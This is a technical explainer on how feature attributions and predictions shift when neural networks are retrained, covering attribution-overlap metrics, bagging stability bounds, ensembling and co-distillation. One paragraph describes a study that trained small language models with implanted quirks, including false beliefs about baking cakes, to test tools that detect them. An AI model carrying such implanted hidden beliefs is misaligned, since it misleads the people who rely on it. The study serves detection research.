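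Gradients and SHAP values measure different things. For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂, the gradient for x₁ is always 2, but the SHAP value for x₁ is zero for any input whose x₁ is average. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six attribution methods on four real datasets and finds that they often disagree about the same model. A check of whether explanations survive retraining therefore has to use the same method on every model.

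### Comparing the attributions of two models

To run the check, a developer retrains the network, keeps the test examples that both versions assign to the same class, and compares the two versions' attributions for that class, calculated with identical settings. Including the other examples would mix changed explanations with changed predictions.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that two models have in common:

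overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) ÷ k

Suppose two networks use 20 features to estimate heart-attack risk, and both classify a patient as high risk.

| Rank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Age |
| 2 | Blood pressure | Pulse |
| 3 | Pulse | Cholesterol |
| 4 | Smoking | Blood pressure |
| 5 | Weight | Diabetes |

The lists share age, blood pressure and pulse, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Some researchers report the Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear on either list. Here it is 3/7, or 0.43, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

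If the two rankings were unrelated, each feature in A's top five would have a 5 in 20 chance of being in B's, so the expected overlap would be 0.25. Two random rankings would share three or more of their top five features about 7 percent of the time. With 47 features, this would happen about 0.6 percent of the time. With only ten, it would happen half the time, and an overlap of 0.6 would mean very little. One patient is weak evidence in any case, so developers should average the overlap over many examples and pairs of models.

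Rank correlation compares the whole order. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σⱼ Dⱼ² / (d(d² − 1))

where Dⱼ is the difference between feature j's two ranks and d is the number of features. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

The choice of measure can change which model looks more stable. Balfaqih and Arief trained models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface, using 20 different splits and seeds. Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable SHAP rankings, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. But the ensembles had the most stable top-five lists, with Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76. A neural network's lists had a similarity of only 0.38, equivalent to two or three shared features out of five. Most of the 47 features hardly mattered, and their order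 was largely noise. Top-k overlap is the better measure when people read only the top of the list.

Developers also have to decide how to handle the sign of each feature's contribution. If they rank features only by the size of the contribution, a feature that raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other counts as agreement.

### Three reasons why attributions disagree

Low overlap may mean that the models really work differently. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can predict the same class everywhere and still have almost entirely unrelated gradients. With two classes, the prediction depends only on whether the output is above or below zero. The proof takes any bounded, reasonably smooth function and shifts it above zero wherever the first classifier predicts "positive" and below zero wherever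 it predicts "negative". Shifting a function by a constant doesn't change its slope, so the second classifier keeps the chosen function's gradients except in a thin strip along the boundary. The theorem shows only that such pairs exist, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary retraining produces them.

The attribution method may also be noisy. Kernel SHAP gives slightly different values for the same model each time it samples new background examples. Caraker and colleagues measured this on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, or 435 pairs of features. They called a pair unstable if the order of its two features changed in more than 10 percent of comparisons. When they explained a single network 20 times, 11 percent of pairs were unstable with 50 background examples and 4 percent with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87 percent of pairs were unstable, so noise in the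 method explains little of the disagreement. Any developer can repeat this check by explaining one network several times. Plain gradients don't need it because they involve no sampling.

When features are correlated, models can rely on different ones and still make nearly the same predictions. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ make identical predictions, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. The feature with the higher SHAP ranking differed in 48 percent of pairs of tree ensembles and 40 percent of pairs of neural networks, compared with the 50 percent expected if the order were random.

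Caraker and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this. Suppose one near-best model relies more on x₁ and another relies more on x₂. If a feature ranking is the same for both models, it must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied.

The ranking of two correlated features can still be stable if one is clearly more important. Another pair of features in the same data had a correlation of 0.82, but its order changed in only 2 percent of comparisons for this reason. In a set of real loan records, all three correlated pairs were stable for the same reason.

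Adding up the SHAP values of a group of correlated features before comparing models shows how much of the disagreement comes from one feature substituting for another. If the group totals match, the models differ only in how they divide the total among the features. That difference may be harmless while the features move together, but it will affect predictions if the correlation later weakens.

As with churn, the test examples should stay the same across retraining runs. Caraker and colleagues usually drew a new split with each seed. When they fixed the split for their tree ensembles, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. They attributed the drop to no longer changing the test set, but fixing the split also fixed the training data.

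### How much attributions change in practice

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets with different seeds, and another 500 with one training example left out each time. They compared the networks' gradient attributions by how many of the top five features they shared. As a baseline, they compared the attributions that one network gives to different people.

| Dataset | Different people, same network | Same person, new seed | Same person, one training example removed |
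|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

This baseline is stricter than chance because some features matter for almost everyone. On the seizure data, two networks' explanations of the same recording were no more alike than one network's explanations of two different recordings. On German Credit, two networks shared between one and two of their top five features, while explanations on Adult were much more stable.

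On all five datasets, removing one training example changed the attributions less than changing the seed did. Training therefore does not always amplify a tiny change until its effect is as large as that of a new seed, although it came close to doing so for predictions on CIFAR-10.

Apicella and colleagues compared attributions among the near-best of their 100 networks per condition, keeping only pairs that predicted the same class. They used four methods:

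- plain gradients
- integrated gradients, which average the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one
- occlusion, which hides part of the input and records how the output changes
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

All four methods gave broadly the same result. As with the predictions, overlap on the tabular data was usually lowest when the starting weights varied, alone or along with everything else. Overlap was higher between networks that differed only in example order or dropout. On the images, overlap depended less on which of these varied.

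Apicella and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent of features. The overlap expected by chance equals the percentage selected, however many features there are, so an overlap of 0.25 is well above chance for the top 5 percent and exactly chance for the top 25 percent. The number of features therefore doesn't support their suggestion that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10 percent is about 307 values. Shared low-level visual features may better explain the agreement there.

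The size of the near-best set was a poor guide to its explanations. On the images, admitting less accurate networks hardly changed the overlap.

### Medical images

In *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, an early study of brain scans, Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of the random seed and the training data. They trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from maps of grey matter, which the disease destroys. For each network, they searched for the smallest area, or mask, where artificially restoring grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy. They then compared how the masks were spread over 120 brain regions.

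The average similarity was 0.69 between networks that differed only in seed and 0.65 between networks from different cross-validation folds. A second test applied one network's mask to another network, which still gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.82 when only the seed differed and 0.78 between folds. These high probabilities are a sign of disagreement, because a mask that hid the evidence both networks relied on would have brought the probability close to zero.

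Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues conclude that how the data is split matters very little compared with the starting weights and the training process. But the folds also had different starting weights, so the experiment shows only that changing the data along with the weights made little further difference. Any two of the five training sets also shared three quarters of their subjects, and new subjects might have made more difference.

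The networks did agree on the broad location. In all five folds, the top five regions included part of the hippocampus and the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus, both of which Alzheimer's is known to affect. Summaries by region may be steadier than maps of single pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that correlations between regional scores stayed stable across seeds, although individual attribution maps can vary.

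Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found much less agreement on chest X-rays. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from the attributions alone, which of two networks had produced them. If its accuracy is M, the consistency of the two networks is

C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

so C is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. With the split fixed and only the seed changed, consistency was 0.33 for SHAP, which means that the classifier was right about 83 percent of the time. With integrated gradients, which they also tested under changes in example order, it was 0.17. On handwritten digits, single networks scored between 0 and 0.07, while support vector machines, which have one best solution for a given dataset, scored 0.94.

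These figures can't be compared with top-k overlap. If one network always gives slightly more weight to a single background pixel, a classifier can identify that network every time, even if both networks rely on the same parts of the lungs. The measure shows that the attributions differ systematically, but not that a doctor would notice the difference.

### Cases in which retraining changes little

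Some attributions are fairly stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.91 between the SHAP rankings of neural networks trained with different seeds on data from elite football. The freight results are a reason for caution, since a high correlation over all features can hide changes among the top-ranked features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranks genes by their influence on a network's output. Using integrated gradients, a gene's percentile rank typically had a standard deviation of about 0.10 across seeds, whereas unrelated rankings would give 0.278.

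Language models provide similar evidence. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, and tested whether tools could detect the quirks from the models' internal activity. They trained each version of the cake-baking model with three different data orders, and the tools' scores barely changed. The training method mattered far more. Across all the quirks, one tool identified the quirk 41 percent of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16 percent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers.

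This is weak evidence that explanations in general survive retraining. The tools did poorly on the cake-baking quirk, and scores that are always low have little room to vary. All the versions also started from the same pretrained model, which usually makes training less sensitive to small changes. The tools don't produce feature attributions, so similar scores don't mean they found the same evidence each time.

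### Whether averaging gives a better explanation

Averaging attributions over several models can reduce how much they vary from run to run. Black and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the agreement between attributions. Caraker and colleagues averaged over 25 tree ensembles on simulated data with feature correlations of 0.9, which reduced the rate at which correlated features changed order from 18.7 to 3.7 percent.

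Averaging worked much more slowly on the two size measurements in the breast cancer data. Their order changed in 45 percent of comparisons with single models, 45 percent with averages of ten and 30 percent with averages of 25. It never changed with averages of 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so every average probably contained the same ones. The number of models needed to keep the risk of a reversed order to 5 percent is about

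M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference in importance between two features and σ is its standard deviation across models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth of σ, the developer needs 271. For truly interchangeable features no number is enough, and the developer should report a tie.

Matijevic and Yau (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that ensembles gain stability but lose interpretability. In an ensemble they examined, which predicts heart disease from six features, one member ranked systolic and diastolic blood pressure as the two most important, while others ranked them lower, some at the bottom. Averaging would give both features a middling score that describes few of the members. They prefer a single network trained with a penalty for disagreement, but they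 compared its SHAP values only with those of one standard network, not across retrainings.

Which side is right depends on what the developer deploys. If the deployed model averages the outputs of its members, its gradient is exactly the average of their gradients:

∇[(1/M) Σₘ fₘ(x)] = (1/M) Σₘ ∇fₘ(x)

The same holds for exact SHAP values that use the same background examples. If people receive the networks' combined prediction, the average accurately explains it, even if no single member works that way. If the developer deploys one network, the average describes how such networks usually behave and may be wrong about the one in use. Caraker and colleagues average the size of the SHAP values and ignore their signs, which gives a different result. If a feature adds 0.3 in one model and subtracts 0.3 in another, its effect on their combined prediction is zero, but its average size is 0.3.

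Averaging does not always make explanations much more consistent. An ensemble of three networks scored 0.34 on the chest X-rays by Watson and colleagues' measure, barely above the 0.33 for single networks. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of spread with any averaged attribution, such as how often each feature appears in the top k. Readers could then tell a feature that every model uses a little from one that half the models use heavily.

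### Stable attributions can still be wrong

An attribution method whose output doesn't depend on the model would pass any retraining check. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cite earlier work in which some popular methods for images gave the same picture for a trained network and for one with random weights.

Deleting features is a better test of whether an attribution describes the model. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five features with the highest SHAP importance with their averages, the predicted probabilities changed by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points when they replaced five random features. The SHAP rankings therefore identified features that the models used, even in the neural networks whose rankings were unstable.

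Even a faithful and stable attribution describes only the model. In the freight data, a destination in Zambia pushed predictions towards surface transport, and a destination in Nigeria pushed them towards air. Balfaqih and Arief suggest that roads and congested ports may be the reason, but note that SHAP values do not establish causation.

Watson and colleagues describe networks that appeared to detect pneumonia but had partly learned to recognise a metal marker that showed which hospital had taken the X-ray. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, so the marker helped the networks predict pneumonia. Networks retrained on the same images could easily learn to use the marker every time, and their attributions would then agree. Testing the networks on X-rays from other hospitals would be more likely to reveal the problem than checking whether their attributions agree.

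## Averaging several trained networks

If retraining changes a network's predictions, a developer can train several networks and average their predictions. This reduces the effect of quirks that any one network has by chance. The more the networks share these quirks, the less averaging reduces their effect, so the benefit depends on what the developer varied between the networks.

### Why averaging helps and where it stops

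Suppose that over many retrainings each network's prediction for a test example has variance s², and that any two networks in the average have correlation r. The variance of the mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by K². There are K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of r·s², so

variance of the mean = [K·s² + K(K − 1)·r·s²]/K² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/K

With s = 0.10, r = 0.6 and K = 5, the variance is 0.0060 + 0.0008 = 0.0068, and the standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.082. Twenty networks would lower it to 0.079. No number of networks would lower it below 0.077, because extra networks shrink only the second term of the variance. If the networks were uncorrelated, five would lower the standard deviation to 0.045.

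When networks share a training sample and differ only in seed, the correlation r between their predictions is the share of the total variance that comes from the sample. That share was 84 percent in the invented example that crossed four samples with three seeds, so averaging networks from five seeds would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.126 to 0.117.

Averaging over seeds reduces the variation much more when the data stay the same, because the seed then causes all the variation and r is zero. *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on about 43 million records to predict clicks on advertisements. The predicted probabilities differed by 0.029 on average between two retrained networks, and by 0.022 when each prediction was the average of two networks. The formula gives 0.029/√2, or about 0.021.

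### What each method averages over

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random seeds. Averaging their predicted probabilities removes part of the variation caused by the seed, but none of the variation caused by which examples are in the training set.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but here they leave it on, run each example through the network about 20 times with different units switched off each time, and average the outputs. Every pass uses the same weights, which the training sample and random seed determined, so averaging mainly removes the noise that dropout adds at prediction time, which a standard network doesn't have.

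Weight averaging also needs only one training run. The developer saves the weights at several points late in the run and averages them into a single network. This smooths out the random movements of the weights near the end of training. It relies on the saved weights lying in the same low region of the loss, so it would usually fail for networks from separate runs. The variance formula describes it only loosely, because averaging weights differs from averaging predictions.

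Bagging trains each network on its own bootstrap sample with its own seed. A variant called subbagging trains each network on a smaller sample drawn without replacement, often half the data. Subbagging takes less compute and performs about as well.

| Method | What varies within the average | Training runs | Network passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
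| Weight averaging | Points late in one run | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble of five | Seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Bag of five | Training samples and seeds | 5 | 5 |

A developer with five machines can train the five networks at the same time, but still has to run all five for every prediction.

### Results on the chemistry datasets

Prastalo and Jablonka compared these methods on their nine datasets. Bags of five networks reduced churn by 40 to 54 percent on every dataset without reducing accuracy. The effects of the other three methods ranged from a 22.3 percent reduction to a 12.5 percent increase, with no consistent direction. The table gives churn in percent between retrained versions of each model.

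| Dataset | Standard | Weight averaging | Dropout | Deep ensemble of five | Bag of two | Bag of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| CYP2D6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Pgp | 10.3 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| BACE | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| TADF | 12.7 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| MOF-thermal | 21.8 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
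| BBB-Martins | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| BBBP | 8.5 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| AMES | 15.2 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 8.0 |

Prastalo and Jablonka describe their main results as averages over three splits, but the figures match only one split. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because bags of five networks reduced churn by 35 to 62 percent across all 27 combinations of dataset and split.

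On MOF-thermal, the only dataset where seeds clearly mattered, weight averaging did about as well as a deep ensemble and used only the compute of a single training run. The same was true on the other two splits.

Bagging also helped a different kind of network, whose input is a graph of a molecule's atoms and bonds. On BACE, bagging five of these networks reduced churn from 23.0 to 10.6 percent and raised accuracy from 74.2 to 78.6 percent.

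Bagging improved the agreement between rankings less on some datasets. On BACE, the number of molecules that two top-ten lists shared rose from about four to between six and seven. On Pgp that number did not rise, and on AMES two bags still shared fewer than two of their top ten molecules.

### How much of the data each method saw

The comparison gives bagging an advantage because each bag was trained on more of the pool. For each retraining, Prastalo and Jablonka used one bootstrap sample of the training pool for standard training, dropout, weight averaging and deep ensembles, but five for each bag. A given molecule is absent from one sample with probability 0.37 and from all five with probability 0.37⁵, or 0.007. A bag of five was therefore trained on about 99 percent of the pool, and any two bags shared nearly all their molecules, while two standard networks shared about 40 percent of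 the pool.

This also departs from the paper's own definition of churn, which compares models trained on independent samples. Under that definition, a bagging method should receive one sample and resample from it. The objection applies less strongly to Prastalo and Jablonka's method, twin-bootstrap, which trains two networks together on two bootstrap samples and penalises disagreement.

Their results for numerical predictions, such as solubility, suggest how large the effect could be. Once the pool is fixed, the networks in a bag are independent draws, so r is zero and averaging K networks should divide the typical difference between two bags by √K. The expected reduction is therefore 29 percent for two networks and 55 percent for five, and the observed reductions were 29 to 32 percent and 55 to 58 percent.

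A model that cannot benefit from bagging would show the same improvement. Suppose a model's prediction for every new molecule is the average solubility of its training molecules. Averaging over many bootstrap samples gives the average of the pool, so bagging cannot make this model depend less on which molecules the chemists collected. Yet in this protocol, bags of five would differ from each other by 55 percent less than single bootstrap averages do. If the chemists collected new molecules each time, a bag of five would be slightly less stable than a simple average over all the data, with 1.2 times the variance.

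The difference in data access could therefore explain the whole gap between bagging and deep ensembles, though it probably doesn't, because a neural network is far more irregular than an average, and bagging is known to reduce the variance of some models with abrupt decision boundaries. But the published figures aren't enough to separate a real benefit of bagging from the advantage of seeing more of the pool. A deep ensemble trained on the entire pool each time might have had less churn than bagging, since only its seeds would have changed, and seeds seem to matter little on most of these datasets.

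A test on disjoint samples would settle this, but Prastalo and Jablonka don't report one. The 4,658 AMES training molecules could be split at random into two halves of 2,329. On each half, a researcher could train a standard network, a deep ensemble of five and a bag of five, with the bag resampling only from its own half. The researcher would then measure how often each method's two versions disagree on the usual test molecules, and repeat this for, say, 20 random splits. If the bags still disagreed about half as often as the standard networks, that would show that bagging reduces dependence on the sample. If they disagreed about as often as the deep ensembles, the published advantage of bagging would have come from the protocol.

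Matijevic and Yau found that averaging 200 bootstrap networks gave more stable predictions than using a single network, on simulated data and three clinical datasets. They measured stability as the distance from the median prediction of bootstrap networks. They acknowledge that an average of such networks will be close to their median almost by construction. The result therefore doesn't show that two ensembles built from different patients would agree.

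### A guarantee for removing one example

Bagging has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers a much smaller change to the training data than drawing a new sample. In learning theory, an algorithm is stable if removing one example from its training data hardly changes its output. Bousquet and Elisseeff used this idea in 2002 to bound a model's error on new data. Roughly, if no single example influences a model much, the model cannot have memorised its examples, so its training error is a better guide to its error on new data.

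Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, use a version based on predictions. Let f(x) be the prediction for x from all n training examples, and f₋ᵢ(x) the prediction without example i. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every dataset of size n and every x,

share of examples i for which |f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)| > ε is at most δ

For algorithms that use a random seed, the definition averages over seeds as well. Soloff and colleagues proved that if predictions lie between 0 and 1, bagging makes any algorithm (ε, δ)-stable whenever

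δε² ≥ [1/(4(n − 1))] × p/(1 − p)

where p is the chance that a bootstrap sample contains a given example, about 0.63. For the 968 BACE molecules the right-hand side is 0.00044. Setting ε to 0.1 gives a δ of 0.044, so at most 43 of the 968 molecules could move a given prediction by more than ten percentage points if a chemist removed them one at a time. The guarantee makes no assumption about the data or the network.

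Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, give the result in a simpler form, in which the same expression limits the average squared change:

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x))² ≤ [1/(4(n − 1))] × p/(1 − p)

For BACE, this makes the typical change at most about 2.1 percentage points.

The proof considers networks trained on every possible bootstrap sample. The bagged prediction is the average over all these networks, and the prediction without example i is the average over those whose samples omit i. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance between a network's prediction and whether its sample contains i, divided by 1 − p. Whether a sample contains one example is almost uncorrelated with whether it contains another, so the squared correlations between the prediction and the inclusion of each example add up to at most about 1. A prediction between 0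 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The squared differences therefore add up to at most about p/(4(1 − p)), regardless of the number of examples. Dividing by n gives the bound, apart from a small correction that replaces n with n − 1.

Training each network on a smaller sample gives a stronger guarantee but usually makes the individual networks less accurate. If each network trains on a tenth of the data, p/(1 − p) falls from 1.72 to 0.11. For subbagging, Soloff and colleagues constructed an algorithm whose instability is within a factor of about three of the bound, so no one can tighten the bound much without assuming more about the algorithm.

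A guarantee is useful because stability is hard to test. Soloff and colleagues cite Kim and Barber's proof that, without assumptions, no test can reliably confirm that an algorithm is stable unless the available dataset is much larger than the training set. If the dataset is no larger than the training set, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and δ = 0.1 would recognise a stable algorithm at most 5.6 percent of the time.

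### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers most training examples but not all, so a few can still have a large effect on a prediction. For example, an algorithm might predict 1 if it saw the test example in training and 0 otherwise. If the test example is in the training data once, 63 percent of the bootstrap samples contain it, so the bagged prediction is 0.63. Removing that example from the training data lowers the prediction to 0.

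The theorem also assumes an average over every possible bootstrap sample. For a finite number of samples B, Soloff and colleagues prove a version that adds √((2/B) ln(4/δ′)) to ε and δ′ to δ. With δ′ = 0.05, the addition to ε is 0.09 for 1,000 networks and 1.3 for five. A probability can change by at most 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the bags of five in the chemistry experiments. In a simulation with a small neural network, Soloff and colleagues averaged 10,000 networks, each trained on 250 of 500 examples. The average was more stable than the single network, whose instability slightly exceeded the theoretical limit.

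Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) found in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* that bagging with too few networks can make a stable model less stable. They studied models that assign a cause of death from interviews with the dead person's relatives. Subbagging could substantially improve unstable classifiers. For stable ones, the random choice of samples added more variation than the averaging removed. By the variance formula, halving this added variation takes four times as many networks.

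Edelhertz and colleagues favour the explanation that bagging improves unstable classifiers by evening out the influence of the training examples. An outlier that strongly affects a single model is missing from 37 percent of the bootstrap samples, so it affects the average less. Bagging's failures on stable classifiers appear to have other causes. Edelhertz and colleagues also tried averaging near-best models from a Rashomon set, all fitted to the full data. This stabilised unstable classifiers only when the models in the set disagreed enough, which is not guaranteed.

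Most importantly for churn, removing one example is very different from collecting a new dataset. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee to removing several examples. For an entirely new sample, the Efron–Stein inequality limits the variance of a prediction to the expected sum of the squared one-example changes. For ordinary bagging, the theorem limits that sum to 0.43, but the variance of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that two bags built from different data will agree, and it does not resolve the objection to the chemistry comparison. With samples a tenth the size of the data, the limit is 0.028, or a standard deviation of 0.17, which is a real but weak guarantee.

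### Stable probabilities and unstable classes

The predicted class can be unstable even when the predicted probability is very stable. If removing one training example moves a probability from 0.501 to 0.499, the predicted class changes. In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. They compared a single network with an average of 1,000 networks, each trained on half of the 60,000 training pictures, and removed 500 training pictures one at a time.

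Averaging raised accuracy from 87.9 to 89.3 percent and left far fewer test pictures with unstable predictions. But for the least stable test picture, the averaged networks' prediction still changed after 96.6 percent of the removals.

The inflated argmax lets a classifier return more than one class when the decision is close. It returns every class that a small change in the probabilities could put clearly in the lead. With two classes and the tolerance the researchers used, it returns both if the higher probability is below about 51.8 percent. Combined with bagging, it guarantees that the answers before and after removing a training example will usually share at least one class. In the Fashion-MNIST test they always did, and the classifier returned an average of 1.018 classes per picture. The rule hardly helped when applied to a single network, because the probabilities changed too much.

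Counting two predictions as consistent whenever they share a class is a lenient standard, since "coat" and "coat or dress" count as consistent. Predicting more than one class also leaves the close cases for someone else to decide, as does an ensemble that gives no answer when its members disagree.

*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) applies the same approach to rankings, which would suit a chemist choosing ten molecules to test. Its method may return more than ten when several are nearly tied, so removing one training example rarely changes the list completely. The guarantee again depends on stable scores, which bagging can supply. It is still unknown whether another method could supply them with less computation and no extra assumptions.

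## Adding a penalty for disagreement during training

Averaging several networks makes every prediction more expensive. A developer can instead change the training loss so that each network's predictions vary less from one run to the next. Most methods of this kind minimise

loss = fit to labels + weight × disagreement

Methods that penalize disagreement differ mainly in what they compare the network with: a twin network trained at the same time, a set of models fitted to resampled data, the previous version of the model, or the network's own earlier predictions.

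The weight on the penalty has to be chosen carefully, because networks can agree without being right. For example, two networks that give every molecule a 50 percent chance of being active agree perfectly but can't distinguish active molecules from inactive ones. Low churn is therefore little evidence of an improvement unless accuracy has been maintained.

### Training two networks to agree

In co-distillation, a developer trains two or more copies of a network at once and penalises each copy for differing from the others. Anil and colleagues let the copies train separately at first, because a barely trained network's predictions are poor targets for the others to match. They then add a term to each copy's loss that measures how far its predictions are from the average of the other copies' predictions. Slightly outdated predictions work almost as well, so the copies can run on separate machines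 and exchange saved weights every 50 steps or so. The developer keeps one copy at the end, so making a prediction takes no more compute than with standard training.

On the advertising data, co-distillation reduced the average difference between two retrainings by 35 percent, from 0.029 to 0.019. Averaging two networks reduced it to 0.022. Each figure varied by about 0.002 over five repetitions, so co-distillation did about as well as averaging, perhaps slightly better, and it requires running only one network instead of two.

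The penalty applies to disagreement between twins trained in the same run, whereas churn is disagreement between networks from different runs. The penalty can still reduce churn because the twins start from different random weights. If a quirk comes from one network's starting weights, its twin probably lacks it, so the penalty discourages the quirk and moves both networks towards something like their average. If they ended exactly at the average of two independent networks, co-distillation would reduce churn as much as averaging does, and the actual results are close to that.

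### Raising confidence as well

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, combined co-distillation with a penalty that makes the networks' predictions more confident. They wanted a remedy that doesn't require control over every source of randomness. Even when they fixed the starting weights, example order and data augmentation, networks trained on graphics processors disagreed on 3.7 percent of CIFAR-10 test images because of rounding.

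Their argument uses the gap between a network's highest and second-highest class probabilities. If p and q are the probabilities that two networks give for an example, the networks can predict different classes only if

Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| > the smaller of the two gaps

Suppose two networks' class probabilities for an example differ by 0.3 in total, summed over the classes. The networks must predict the same class if the gap between the two highest probabilities is 0.4 in both networks, but they may predict different classes if one network's gap is 0.1. A developer can therefore reduce churn by widening these gaps or by bringing the two networks' probabilities closer together.

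An entropy penalty widens the gaps. The formula is the same as for label entropy, but with one network's class probabilities in place of the shares of runs. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so penalising it pushes the network towards a single class. But this penalty acts on each network alone and could leave two networks confident of opposite answers. Co-distillation brings the probabilities together, but it tends to increase entropy, which leaves the gaps narrow. The combined loss is

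loss = fit₁ + fit₂ + β × symmetric KL(p₁, p₂) + α × (entropy₁ + entropy₂)

where the subscripts refer to the two networks, and β and α are weights.

The table gives churn between independent runs, with accuracy in brackets, both in percent. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.72 (94.0) | 26.77 (73.3) | 15.22 (76.0) |
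| Entropy penalty only | 5.59 (94.1) | 26.55 (73.2) | 14.92 (76.4) |
| Co-distillation only | 4.29 (94.6) | 17.70 (76.6) | 11.45 (76.7) |
| Both | 4.21 (94.6) | 17.09 (76.5) | 11.05 (76.6) |
| One network distilled from two | 4.47 (94.6) | 18.86 (76.3) | 12.92 (75.8) |

Together, the two penalties reduced churn by 26 to 36 percent and slightly raised accuracy. Nearly all of the reduction came from co-distillation. Adding the entropy penalty lowered churn by only a further 0.1 to 0.6 points, and on ImageNet this gain was about as large as the standard deviation of the churn measurements. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also report results for the penalty weights that gave the lowest churn on the test set, which exaggerates small gains like these.

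Better accuracy explains only part of the drop in churn. On CIFAR-100, training with both penalties instead of standard training reduced churn from 26.8 to 17.1 percent, a relative drop of 36 percent, while the error rate fell from 26.7 to 23.5 percent, a relative drop of about 12 percent. Churn was therefore close to the error rate under standard training but underestimated it for the penalised networks.

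The last row of the table shows distillation, an older approach in which the developer trains two networks and then trains a third to match their average. It takes three training runs instead of two and gave slightly more churn than co-distillation.

The entropy penalty can make a network's predicted probabilities less reliable. On ImageNet, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was 3.7 percentage points under standard training and 6.2 with the entropy penalty alone. Co-distillation alone reduced the gap to 2.4, and using both gave 3.9. A hospital or lender that acts on probabilities would probably do better without the entropy penalty.

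Applying the penalty at full strength from the start lowers accuracy, because the networks are still poor classifiers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got better results by increasing the penalty's weight β steadily than by switching it on after a delay. They believe the two networks need to start aligning before they have diverged too far, which fits the evidence that training runs diverge very early.

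All the networks for a dataset had the same training examples, so these experiments show that co-distillation reduces churn from seeds and rounding, but not whether it reduces churn from changes in the training sample.

### Twins with different training samples

The twin-bootstrap method of Prastalo and Jablonka aims to reduce the churn that comes from the training sample. It works as follows:

1. Draw two bootstrap samples from the training pool, one for each network.
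2. Take a batch from each sample and run both networks on both batches.
3. Calculate each network's loss on the labels of its own batch.
4. Calculate the symmetric KL between the two networks' predictions on both batches, multiply it by a weight λ, and add it to the two losses.
5. Adjust both networks to lower the total, and repeat with the next two batches.
6. When training ends, average the two networks' predictions.

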